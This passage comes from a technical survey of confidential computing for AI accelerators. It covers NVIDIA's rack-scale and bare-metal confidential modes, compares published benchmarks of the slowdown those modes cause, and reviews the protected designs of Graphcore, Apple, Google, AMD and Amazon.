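NVIDIA's account lists GPU memory among the things the rack protects, but does not explain whether Rubin encrypts this memory or relies on sealed packaging, as the H100 does. It also does not mention whether the Vera CPU's memory encryption changes with every write, which would be necessary to stop an attack like TEE.fail. NVIDIA calls the rack one domain but describes the attestation as "device attestation", which suggests that each chip still signs its own report. A verifier would then have to collect at least 108 reports and confirm that they all come from the same rack. A single report for the whole rack would be simpler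 to check, but NVIDIA does not promise one.

In MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*, NVIDIA's Ian Buck put production of the racks at more than 1,000 a month, or over 72,000 GPUs. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, had them by 1 October 2026, according to Patrizio (2026) in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*. Oracle had them later that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs land in Oracle Cloud's multi-gigawatt deployment*.

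The rack was already shipping, but neither CoreWeave nor Google Cloud had put its confidential computing on general sale. In October CoreWeave said it "intends" to extend NVIDIA's confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink, starting with selected servers. Google Cloud already offered confidential virtual machines with Blackwell GPUs but still only planned rack-scale protection, according to dpa-AFX's *Google Cloud, NVIDIA To Make Vera Rubin-Powered A5X Instances Generally Available* (2026).

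### When the tenant runs the host

For these plans, CoreWeave and Google chose bare-metal servers, which a customer rents whole, without the provider's hypervisor. On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, a version of confidential computing for such servers. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that it is meant for AI developers who want to run their models in other companies' data centres. The developer manages the entire software stack, and NVIDIA relies on hardware isolation, attestation and access controls to keep the machine's owner out.

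NVIDIA now distinguishes three ways to deploy confidential computing:

| Deployment | What the tenant controls | Outside the trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential virtual machine | The virtual machine and its programs | The host's privileged software |
| Confidential containers | The containers | The host's privileged software |
| Confidential Bare Metal | The host and all its software | The owner of the infrastructure |

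Suppose the company rents a bare-metal server for its tumour-finding model. The company runs the host operating system itself and checks the hardware's attestation before loading the weights. It gains direct control of the machine, but its trusted computing base now includes the host operating system and everyone who administers it.

This suits a company that mainly wants to protect its own weights, but it is worse for the hospital. NVIDIA states that the tenant's host software and administrators remain trusted. Here the tenant is the company, so one of its administrators could read the scans on the host. With a confidential virtual machine, the hospital could at least check the software's fingerprint and look for a design that gives the company's staff no access.

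Bare metal also makes physical attacks matter more relative to software attacks. A provider that no longer runs the hypervisor has fewer ways to attack through software, although it may still control the network and the server's management hardware. It still houses the machine, so it could attach an interposer. Intel and AMD exclude that attack from their threat models, and some of the systems NVIDIA listed for the launch are eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 processors, the type Intel and AMD make. A company that distrusts its provider enough to want Confidential Bare Metal should therefore ask how the provider controls physical access.

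At the same time, NVIDIA extended support to its Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks, which join 72 Blackwell GPUs. The model developer Cohere plans to use Confidential Bare Metal in its Model Vault service, and Google plans to use it on its own Grace Blackwell racks.

### Traffic and storage outside the boundary

The largest training runs need more than one rack, but NVIDIA's confidential computing extends only across a single rack. NVIDIA sells a unit of seven Vera Rubin racks with 504 GPUs, and it connects racks through InfiniBand or Ethernet networks.

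GPU traffic between servers normally uses GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the CPU. In August 2025 NVIDIA listed this feature as incompatible with its confidential modes on both Hopper and Blackwell. In these modes, the sending GPU encrypts data into a bounce buffer, the virtual machine decrypts it and encrypts it again for the network, and the receiving server reverses these steps. The data is therefore encrypted and decrypted three times, compared with none on ordinary servers. TDISP could avoid this because it applies to any PCIe device that supports it, so a virtual machine could admit a network card as well as a GPU.

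Providers' own network encryption does not protect customers' data from the provider. CoreWeave, for example, encrypts its backbone with MACsec, a standard for protecting Ethernet links. MACsec normally protects each link separately, so the switches in between handle plaintext. This helps against someone who taps a cable, but a customer who wants to exclude the provider must encrypt the data before it leaves the virtual machine.

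In August 2025, Protected PCIe did not support multicast, which lets a GPU send the same data to several others at once. Without it, a GPU sharing a result with the other seven in its server may need to send it seven times or pass it along a chain. NVIDIA listed this limit only for Hopper.

Customers are still responsible for protecting stored data. In the confidential container design that NVIDIA describes, the stored model stays encrypted until attestation succeeds. But anything the program later writes to disk, such as a patient's report or a partially trained model, needs its own encryption, with keys that the host never receives.

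Unless it is paired with one of NVIDIA's own CPUs, a confidential GPU still needs an Intel or AMD processor with a TEE, so a hospital with older servers would have to replace their processors as well as its GPUs. In August 2025, using an Intel processor also required a modified version of Linux on the host.

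## What confidential mode costs in speed (2024 to 2026)

Published estimates of the speed lost to confidential mode range from nothing measurable to about 40%. A company that lost 40% would have to rent five GPUs to serve as many users as three had served. Slalom lost far more, running VGG16 at roughly a fifth of the unprotected GPU's speed.

### Figures that disagree

Most studies measure throughput, the number of tokens per second a system generates across all users. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal speed in confidential mode, based on a July 2026 test on an HGX B300 server. Across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, the loss ranged from 1.0% to 7.5%, and only two combinations reached 98%.

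*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported a speed loss below 7% for most typical queries on the H100. Both lead authors work for Phala Network, which promotes its own confidential GPU services in *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter*. The smallest model tested lost 8.8% on the newer H200, and users of the two smaller models waited 18% to 26% longer for the first token. A 70-billion-weight model on the H100 lost almost no speed, but it produced only 2.5 tokens a second, less than half the rate that Zhu and colleagues consider necessary for comfortable reading. At that speed, any fixed delay is a small share of the total time.

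*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a much larger slowdown. The paper, from Anonym, part of Mozilla, reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models on one H100 in Google's cloud, but it divides the difference by the confidential speed. Relative to normal speed, the smaller model lost 15.0%, falling from 1,459 tokens a second to 1,239, and the larger one lost 17.5%.

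Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, reported an even larger overhead of 35.0% to 62.8% on an H200. They probably also calculated it relative to the confidential speed, because the delay between tokens grew by a similar 35.2% to 73.9%. If so, confidential mode reduced speed by 26% to 39%. Some of the researchers work for Scontain, which sells confidential computing software.

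*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a throughput loss of 4.4% to 7.5% on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The team works at ETH Zurich, and Intel paid for part of the research. Asad and Grunseid, whose company sells confidential computing, published both very high and very low losses for Blackwell B200 GPUs. The table gives every loss as a share of normal throughput.

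| Study | GPU | Model | Load | Loss | Sells the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Llama-3.1-8B | One request at a time | 6.9% | Yes |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama2-7B | Several batch sizes and prompt lengths | 4.4% to 7.5% | No |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15.0% | Not apparent |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B | 5 requests a second | 17.5% | Not apparent |
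| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | Batches of 1 to 64, short texts | About 26% to 39% | Yes |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, stock software | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34% to 39% | Yes |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once | 1.5% | Yes |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once | 2.8% to 3.6% | Yes |
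| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0% to 7.5% | Yes |

People with something to sell reported both the highest and the lowest losses, so commercial interest doesn't explain the spread. It has more influence on which number they put in the headline. Measurement errors explain some of the spread. One of Asad and Grunseid's early runs showed a 16% loss on a workload whose actual loss was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. The pair restarted the machine before every later run.

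### The cost of each command

Asad and Grunseid trace most of the remaining disagreement to two separate overheads. The first is a fixed delay each time the CPU sends the GPU a command to run a program. On one B200, a command took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. They attribute the difference to the encrypted channel between the driver and the GPU System Processor.

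Confidential mode hardly slows a program once it is running, unless the program lets the GPU fetch data from the CPU's memory on demand. In *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, Yang, Sonji and Jog ran standard benchmarks on an H100 at the University of Virginia and found that the GPU's own computing time rose by 0.48% on average. Programs that fetched data on demand ran 189 times slower on average, because every fetched page must be encrypted.

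A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each of these steps takes many commands. Asad and Grunseid's model is therefore

extra time per step = number of commands × 12 µs

The test used a synthetic program that imitates a 36-layer language model writing eight answers at once. Each step needs 181 commands, so the predicted extra time is about 2.2 milliseconds per step.

| How the CPU sends the step | Normal | Confidential | Rise |
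|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate commands | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs (140%) |
| One recorded graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs (4%) |

The measured rise for separate commands was 3.7 ms, two-thirds more than predicted, or 20.5 µs per command instead of 12. Asad and Grunseid don't discuss this gap, but they call 12 µs a floor, and they measured about 31 µs per command when all eight GPUs were in confidential mode. Queuing may explain some of the gap. Yang and colleagues found that in confidential mode the wait between one launch and the next was 1.43 times as long, and the wait between a program's launch and its start was 2.32 times as long. Copying the chosen token back to the CPU is too quick to matter here, at about 5 µs in a smaller version of the test.

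Asad and Grunseid then checked the model against a real serving system, vLLM running Qwen3.5-9B. The slowdown was 2.28 ms per step, which they describe as an exact match for vLLM's roughly 185 commands. The match is weaker than it sounds because they worked backward from the measured slowdown, dividing it by 12 µs. At 20.5 µs per command, the same slowdown would mean only 111 commands. The 12 µs figure is best treated as a lower bound, and the formula as a guide to what to fix.

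The older H100 results also fit a fixed delay per step. Zhu and colleagues' figures imply that each token took 7.6 ms in normal mode for an 8-billion-weight model and 14.3 ms for a 14-billion-weight one. Confidential mode added about 0.6 ms to the first and 0.7 ms to the second. Because this delay was nearly constant, the percentage loss fell from 6.9% to 4.6% as the model grew. Larger batches also make the delay a smaller share of each step, which is why Chrapek and colleagues and Schambach and colleagues saw the loss shrink as they added requests.

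The obvious remedy is to send fewer commands. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU commands that the CPU can launch with a single command, and recording the whole step cut the rise to 4%. Real serving systems can rarely record a whole step. vLLM breaks its graph at every attention layer, so on Qwen3.5-9B it still lost 33% with graphs, compared with 48% without them. These tests used batches of eight, and Asad and Grunseid estimate that the loss with graphs would fall towards 15% at the larger batch sizes of a busy service.

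A company with few users might spend less without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues compared rental prices for running Llama2-7B and found that a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as an Intel processor running the whole model inside a TDX virtual machine. The GPU's cost per token fell to the processor's level at batches of 128, or at smaller batches when prompts were long.

### Waiting for each token

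The worst slowdowns on a single GPU came from pauses between steps. After each step, the serving software copies the new tokens to the CPU and plans the next step. SGLang, a serving system similar to vLLM, normally lets the GPU start the next step during this copy. In confidential mode, the copy goes through a bounce buffer, and CUDA makes the software wait until it finishes. With 64 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and the average delay between tokens rose from 5.48 ms to 8.28 ms.

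Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, lost only 1.7% to 2.8% of its speed in confidential mode on the same hardware. SGLang cannot overlap this model's steps in either mode because each step depends on the end of the previous one, so confidential mode could not slow it by preventing overlap.

For other models, the fix is to have a separate worker thread do the waiting so that the main scheduler can continue. This asynchronous readback cut the delay between tokens from 8.68 ms to 5.63 ms, about the same as in normal mode. With the readback fix and graphs, a 72-billion-weight model lost at most 0.6% of its speed as the load rose from 1 to 32 requests. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%, so Asad and Grunseid's headline figure of "under 1%" for a single GPU describes the better cases.

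They also had to repair the software that picks the fastest version of each GPU program by timing several candidates. Confidential mode disables the usual timers because precise timing could leak information, and the readings can come out negative. The repaired software reads a different clock on the GPU.

None of this was standard in the released serving systems that Asad and Grunseid tested, and NVIDIA's July benchmark ran SGLang with added patches. A customer who installs an ordinary release should therefore expect results closer to the 34% to 39% row of the table until the fixes arrive. Missing overlap may also explain the high losses that Wang et al. and Schambach et al. measured, but neither group profiled its system closely enough to tell.

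### Traffic between GPUs

The second slowdown appears only when a model is spread over several GPUs. Blackwell encrypts all NVLink traffic, which slowed direct transfers between four B200s by 11% to 18%. The most important operation is the all-reduce, in which the GPUs add up their partial results and each receives the total. Its speed fell from 185 to 156 GB a second. Asad and Grunseid report this as a 10% loss, but it is 16% by their figures. Very short messages took about four times as long, 14.5 µs instead of 3.7 µs.

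How much of this a user notices depends on how long the GPUs spend waiting for one another. At the measured speeds, each all-reduce takes 185/156 = 1.19 times as long. If a step normally spends a tenth of its time waiting for these transfers, it grows by

0.10 × 19% = 1.9%

A bigger batch does not dilute this cost as it does the first, because more requests also mean more data to exchange.

Confidential mode slows a model mostly while it reads the prompt, because the GPUs exchange results for all the prompt's tokens at once and have to wait for them. While writing the answer, they exchange results for only one token per request at each step, and other delays mostly hide the time spent on encryption. The proportional loss is therefore smaller for longer answers. On eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its speed when answers were 256 tokens long and 1.1% when they were 2,048.

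The 1.1% figure comes from a single run. Another single run at the same settings gave 4.8%, and two sets of five runs had medians of 2.8% and 3.6%. Differences of a percentage point or two between published figures therefore mean very little.

The slowdown also depends on how a company divides its model among GPUs. In tensor parallelism, the column-by-column split described earlier, the GPUs must combine their results after every layer. MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.5-397B are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The company can put whole experts on different GPUs and let each GPU do all the attention for its own requests. The GPUs then exchange only the tokens that need an expert on another GPU.

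Asad and Grunseid measured the loss for both arrangements, with 32 simultaneous requests and answers of 256 tokens:

| Prompt length (tokens) | Attention split between GPUs (MiniMax-M2.7, 4 GPUs) | Attention whole on each GPU (Qwen3.5-397B, 8 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 | 14.5% | 1.9% |

The columns differ in model and number of GPUs as well as in arrangement, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the split. The opposite trends still fit the explanation, since longer prompts add more attention results to exchange in the first column and more uninterrupted computing in the second.

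Using fewer GPUs also reduces the slowdown. On four B200s instead of eight, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 1.5% to encryption and still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. This result reflects how little the model gained from the extra four GPUs as much as it reflects the effect of encryption.

### Loading a model

Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB a second for large encrypted transfers between the CPU and the GPU, with one CPU core doing the encryption for each GPU. Using more threads did not help, and with 16 threads the speed from CPU to GPU fell to 5.4 GB a second. Adding GPUs raises the total speed because each GPU has its own CPU core for encryption.

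Elsewhere in the same paper, Asad and Grunseid give 3.5 GB a second for confidential transfers and 51.6 for normal ones, without reconciling this with the 10. Yang and colleagues reached at most 3.03 on an H100. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model whose files take up 16.07 GB, would need at least the following time to cross to the GPU:

| Transfer speed | Time |
|---|---|
| 51.6 GB/s (normal mode) | 0.3 seconds |
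| 10 GB/s | 1.6 seconds |
| 3.5 GB/s | 4.6 seconds |

Reading the files from disk adds to all three. A service that keeps one model loaded has this delay once, but one that switches between models has it at every switch. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues made a single H100 take turns between three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Normal mode handled 45% to 70% more requests than confidential mode, so confidential mode handled 31% to 41% fewer than normal mode. With a 40-second limit, the confidential server met the deadline for 50% of requests and the normal one for 70%. With an 80-second limit, both met it for over 90%.

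If the tumour-finding company served several models, it would do better to keep them all in GPU memory than to swap them. Where swapping is unavoidable, *PipeLLM* (2024) reduces the delay in software by predicting which data the GPU will need next and encrypting it while the GPU is still busy. The paper acknowledges that this creates new side channels. None of these studies measured a GPU that used TDISP, which needs no software encryption.

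### Training

GPUs that train a model together have to share their adjustments to the weights at every step. When Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-weight model split by tensor on eight B200s, confidential mode lengthened each step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or 13%. Steps took 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size, split by expert. They attribute the whole difference to encrypted traffic between GPUs, so the software fixes for serving would not recover it. The loss was 24% when they trained the first model with 8-bit numbers, but 16-bit numbers were faster in both modes.

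An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), estimated a much larger slowdown. NVIDIA had not yet released a driver for several confidential GPUs in one virtual machine, so Lee, Wang and colleagues emulated the encrypted links by running encryption as ordinary GPU programs. With four GPUs, training steps took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019.

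They traced the slowdown to the number of separate encrypted messages. In the usual all-reduce, *n* GPUs pass pieces of the data round a ring in 2(n − 1) rounds, and in every round each GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another. With *k* all-reduces per training step, each GPU performs

4 × k × (n − 1)

cryptographic operations. GPT-2 XL needed 142 all-reduces, so four GPUs made that 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704. Bundling the adjustments into fewer, larger messages cut the slowdown to about three times. The B200 measurements suggest that real link encryption is much cheaper than this emulation, though the two studies also trained very different models.

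On a single GPU, confidential mode slows training mainly by slowing the transfer of training data to the GPU. When Yang and colleagues trained six image classifiers on an H100, confidential mode reduced throughput by 24% on average with batches of 64 small photographs and by 7.3% with batches of 1,024.

### What nobody has measured well

Models too large for one server have to send data between machines, and none of these studies ran such a model in confidential mode. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier measurements of 3 GB a second between confidential GPU machines, compared with 40 GB a second between ordinary ones. They add that encrypting the network can bring an overhead of up to 90%. Many services also read prompts on one set of machines and write answers on another, so they have to copy a large working memory across the network for every request. Asad and Grunseid expect this to be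 hard in confidential mode but did not test it.

Start-up time is almost as uncertain. Schambach and colleagues found that attesting a TDX virtual machine and an H200 averaged 1.16 seconds over 100 attempts. Their verifier ran on the same computer, with Intel's certificates already stored there, and it skipped an explicit check of the processor's signed report because the processor was a pre-production model. In real use, network delays, booting the virtual machine and loading the weights would add to this time. Start-up time hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks, but it does for a service that starts and stops machines as demand changes.

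There is also little evidence about the slowest requests, which users notice most. Wang and colleagues reported only averages and medians. One of their results shows why a single percentage for the slowdown can mislead. Qwen3-30B reached its maximum throughput at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and at about 40 in normal mode. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in normal mode. Wang and colleagues recommend reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity on a single H100 and then testing with the service's own traffic.

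## Trusted execution on Apple, Google and other accelerators (2022 to 2026)

Most of these measurements are of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs because few other accelerators for rent have a TEE. Several other companies have built one, or something similar. Graphcore, a British chipmaker, made a prototype with Microsoft. Apple and Google run protected chips for their own services, and AMD added a TEE to the GPUs it launched in 2026. Amazon protects the server around its chips instead.

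### Graphcore's prototype

*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes security extensions for Graphcore's GC200 processor. Vaswani and Volos had emulated Graviton because they could not change a GPU, but this time they worked with a chipmaker and could build the protection into silicon. The extensions take up less than 1% of the chip and leave the computing cores and their memory unchanged.

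The GC200, which Graphcore calls an intelligence processing unit (IPU), suits a TEE better than a GPU does. It has 1,472 small cores, each with its own on-chip memory, for a total of about 900 MB. Because a compiler decides in advance what each core does and when it exchanges data with the others, the IPU's TEE can work on a server whose CPU has no TEE. A GPU takes commands from a driver throughout the job, so the driver needs a CPU TEE.

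Suppose the company wants to train its tumour-finding network on the hospital's scans, using a rented server that neither of them trusts. The job would run like this:

1. The company compiles the network on its own computer and encrypts the result. The hospital encrypts its scans. Both upload the encrypted files, along with fresh public keys.
2. The host asks a small security chip on the IPU's circuit board to start a protected job. The security chip switches the IPU into a trusted mode, which shuts the host out of its settings and memory, and wipes the memory.
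3. The security chip signs a report that covers the IPU's settings, the job and the identities of both parties.
4. The hospital and the company each check the report, then send the security chip their decryption keys in encrypted form. They can now go offline.
5. The IPU fetches the encrypted program and scans from the host's memory, decrypts them on the chip and trains the network.
6. The IPU encrypts the trained network with a key that only the agreed recipients can obtain.

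The host still delivers the files and could try to swap or repeat parts of them. To prevent this, the software splits each file into pieces of at most 1 KB and gives each piece an initialization vector built from the name of the data stream and the piece's position in it. Each core raises an alarm if a piece arrives with any vector other than the next one in the sequence. The H100's message counters serve the same purpose, but they need trusted software running on the CPU.

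The security chip on Graphcore's GC200 board generates its own secret the first time it starts and never exposes it, even to the manufacturer, whereas NVIDIA burns a private key into each H100 in the factory.

Vaswani and colleagues trained three image classifiers on small photographs. The largest, ResNet-110, took 1,123 seconds with protection and 1,089 without, a 3% overhead. The overhead for the smallest, ResNet-20, was 58%, so the paper's headline figure of "less than 5%" applies only to the best case. Loading keys into the encryption engines took almost all of the extra time, and encrypted transfers accounted for 1.3% of it. That supports the researchers' view that the overhead would be negligible for a job lasting days, although they did not run one. Even with the chip slowed to 900 MHz, the protected IPU was 13 to 17 times faster than a 48-core virtual machine with AMD's SEV-SNP.

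The prototype supported only one IPU, and the links between IPUs had no encryption. The security chip was separate from the IPU, so an attacker with probes could tap the connection between them. The program that loads the network onto the cores did not yet check its fingerprint. Vaswani and colleagues also left inference for later, though a hospital would need it to send scans one at a time. The 2023 conference version, *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, gives the same headline figures. Graphcore does not appear to have turned the extensions into a product.

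### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too demanding for the models on its phones and computers. PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips, inside Apple's infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*.

In PCC, Apple wrote the software, designed the chips and ran the servers, so the design has to limit what Apple itself can do. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* names five requirements:

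- **Stateless computation:** the servers use a request only to answer it and keep nothing afterwards.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** technical controls, not just company policy, have to uphold the promises.
- **No privileged runtime access:** Apple's engineers have no way to look inside a running server, even to fix a fault.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker cannot single out one person's requests without attacking the whole system.
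- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can check the software that the servers run.

The last requirement matters most. Apple publishes the software images for its servers, and a user's phone checks that a server is running an approved image before sending it any data. If Apple altered the software to keep copies of requests, phones would not send data to servers running it until Apple approved the new image, and researchers could then examine the published version. The hospital in the earlier example had to find out for itself which fingerprint to expect from a server, but PCC users' phones do this for them.

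Researchers can inspect the images with Apple's tools and get access to PCC servers in a special research mode, which is more than most confidential computing services allow. Apple offers rewards of up to $1 million for serious vulnerabilities, according to Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers* (2026). However, the images are compiled programs, which are laborious to analyse, and nobody outside Apple can easily check that the chips behave as Apple describes. A chip that behaved differently could report an approved image while running something else.

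### Apple on Google's servers

In June 2026, Apple announced that it would run its most demanding PCC requests, such as complex reasoning, on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud. Apple had worked with Google to build its next generation of models. NVIDIA says the GPUs are Blackwells in confidential mode. The servers also use Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. PCC continues to run on Apple's own chips as well, and InfoQ (2026) describes the change as an expansion rather than a migration.

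This is probably the most prominent use of NVIDIA's confidential mode so far, and Apple's additions are a fair guide to what a careful customer thinks it lacks. Apple puts the host's firmware and operating system back into the trusted computing base and applies the same rules to them as to its own code. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop side-channel attacks from outside the virtual machine. The attack that reconstructed prompts from a tokenizer's memory accesses required control of the hypervisor, so it would be much harder if nobody could secretly change the hypervisor.

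Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the PCC fleet. For the most sensitive components, attestation depends on at least two security chips or processors from independent vendors. Both measures limit the attack described in TEE.fail, which Chuang and colleagues had published eight months earlier. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could still forge a TDX report for their own machine, but that machine would not be on the ledger, and the report would lack the second vendor's signature.

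These measures are weaker against Google itself, because it houses the machines and makes the Titan chip. If Titan is the second root of trust, as seems likely, a physical attack on a listed server's Intel processor might be enough for someone with Google's resources to defeat them. The ledger also does not stop anyone from tapping a listed machine's main memory. Apple's users therefore depend more on physical security at Google's data centres than they did when Apple ran everything.

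Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), of Google, say the platform meets Apple's security and transparency goals. Apple, however, said that PCC on Google Cloud would build up to the full set of protections over a summer preview period. It planned to publish an updated security guide later in 2026. InfoQ noted that the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions were involved or how much capacity Apple would use.

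### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It uses Google's Gemini models to handle sensitive requests from phones, such as those involving audio or screen contents. The models run on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the accelerators Google designs for neural networks.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes two kinds of protected machine. Ordinary servers run in confidential virtual machines with AMD's SEV-SNP. The models run on a "hardened TPU platform", which Google introduced with Trillium, its sixth generation of TPUs, and markets as the Titanium Intelligence Enclave. The platform admits only attested software and gives administrators no way to log in or run their own commands. Google describes it as "comparable to a typical TEE", but does not publish how the TPU blocks access by its host in as much detail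 as Gu and colleagues reconstructed for the H100.

A request passes through several steps.

1. The phone sends the encrypted request through a relay run by another company. The relay hides the phone's internet address, so that nobody inside Google can pick out one person's traffic.
2. A frontend server in a confidential virtual machine receives the request and passes it to other protected servers, which choose a TPU machine.
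3. The TPU machine runs the model and returns the answer by the same kind of encrypted connection. At each connection, the servers check each other's credentials.
4. The system discards the data when the user's session ends.

The security firm NCC Group examined the service for Google. Its public report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), explains how a phone decides whether to trust the frontend server. The phone's software comes with a public key. A Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key and uses it for a server only if the server presents a token from Borg Prime, the system that schedules jobs across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation report.

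The phone therefore does not check what software is running on the TPU. It relies on Google's internal services to have done so. This is the main difference from PCC, and it limits what an outsider can verify:

| | Apple's PCC | Google's Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Published software | The programs themselves | Fingerprints of the programs |
| Who checks the server's software | The user's phone | Google's internal services |
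| Outside scrutiny | Open to researchers, with rewards | A commissioned audit |
| Rests on the company's word | That Apple's chips report honestly | That Google's chips and internal services behave honestly |

A published fingerprint is useful only to someone who has the program to compare with it. Google says a later release will let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and confirm that only approved, inspectable programs are running. That would bring the service much closer to Apple's.

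### What the auditors found

Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on the review between spring and autumn 2025, including 15 on the public report. They found a timing leak in the relay that might unmask a particular user under certain conditions, ways to overload parts of the system, and a weakness in the connection protocol that might allow some attacks. They rated the relay leak's exploitability as low, and the overall risk of the other problems as low. Google replied that the relay's many users produce enough noise to hide any one of them.

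The audit did not cover AMD's confidential computing platform or the phone apps. The TPU platform, which does the AI work and is the part of the system least like a standard TEE, received some of the lightest scrutiny. The audit covered it only in a 21-person-day review of the whole architecture, while the detailed code reviews covered the frontend server, the relay and the encrypted connections.

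Anderson and colleagues concluded that users have strong protection against a rogue Google employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose their data. They consider this unavoidable because any practical AI model has to compute on unencrypted data, so whoever designs the chip could build in a hidden way to extract it. Computing on encrypted data would avoid the problem, but they estimate that modern AI needs millions to billions of times more computation than the tasks such methods can handle.

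They are right about the chip, but their example of how Google might abuse its position doesn't require the chip to misreport anything. Google would have Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified frontend server, which would send a copy of each request elsewhere. A phone that checked the server's software against a public list could catch this, at least if the server's AMD processor reported accurately. Anderson and colleagues say they know of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google left out. Publishing software images, as Apple does, looks like one, and Google's plans for outside inspection suggest that it sees the gap too.

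### AMD's Instinct GPUs

AMD, which makes the Instinct data-centre GPUs, is NVIDIA's most direct competitor. It had the CPU side of accelerator protection early, with its SEV-TIO design (AMD, 2023). But the GPU must also support TDISP, and AMD calls extending protection from the CPU to accelerators a "key challenge" in securing AI.

The Instinct MI350 series provides only partial protection. AMD (2025) lists a secure boot process, which runs only trusted firmware, and an attestation feature that shows the GPU is genuine. These protect the hospital from a counterfeit GPU or altered firmware, but they don't by themselves stop a host from reading GPU memory. For a later member of the series, the MI350P, AMD advertises "Confidential AI" when a customer combines the GPU with an EPYC 9005 processor using SEV. AMD's wording doesn't make clear how much of the protection covers the GPU and how much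 covers only the virtual machine running on the processor.

AMD makes a much clearer claim for the MI455X, which it launched in 2026. In a July white paper, AMD says that the chip supports a TEE with Trusted I/O and that, like NVIDIA's GPUs, it has its own root of trust and uses SPDM. A virtual machine's protection can extend over several GPUs, with optional AES-GCM encryption of traffic on the links between them. A Helios rack holds up to 72 of these GPUs, the same number as NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack.

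AMD says its network cards also support a TEE with Trusted I/O, which might let data move between servers without the repeated encryption used in NVIDIA's confidential modes. AMD has not published measurements of this or of the speed of its confidential GPUs.

AMD expected customers to deploy the MI455X in volume in the second half of 2026, and the MI430X, a sister chip for scientific computing, to arrive in 2027. AMD (2026) also lists encrypted links for the whole series. AMD is therefore the closest to offering a second source of confidential GPUs, but as of December 2026 its claims had received none of the outside testing that Gu and colleagues gave the H100.

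### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon designs two accelerators, Trainium mainly for training and Inferentia for inference, and rents them through its cloud service, AWS. AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company as saying that no Amazon employee has any mechanism to access a customer's virtual machine, or the data that a customer sends to an accelerator or GPU. This claim covers both Trainium and Inferentia.

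AWS bases its claim of confidential computing on the Nitro System, the hardware and software that host its virtual machines. Separate circuit boards handle storage and networking, a security chip protects the firmware, and the hypervisor has no administrator login. AWS describes no TEE inside the accelerator. It argues that its hypervisor deserves trust, whereas other designs treat the hypervisor as hostile.

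*Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists evidence for Amazon's security claims, including a 2023 review by NCC Group that affirmed them, contract terms that restrict access by Amazon's staff, and a new component called the Nitro Isolation Engine. Amazon's engineers wrote 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that this engine keeps virtual machines apart. That is stronger evidence about software than any maker of a confidential GPU has published. But the proof does not show a remote customer that a particular server is running the engine.

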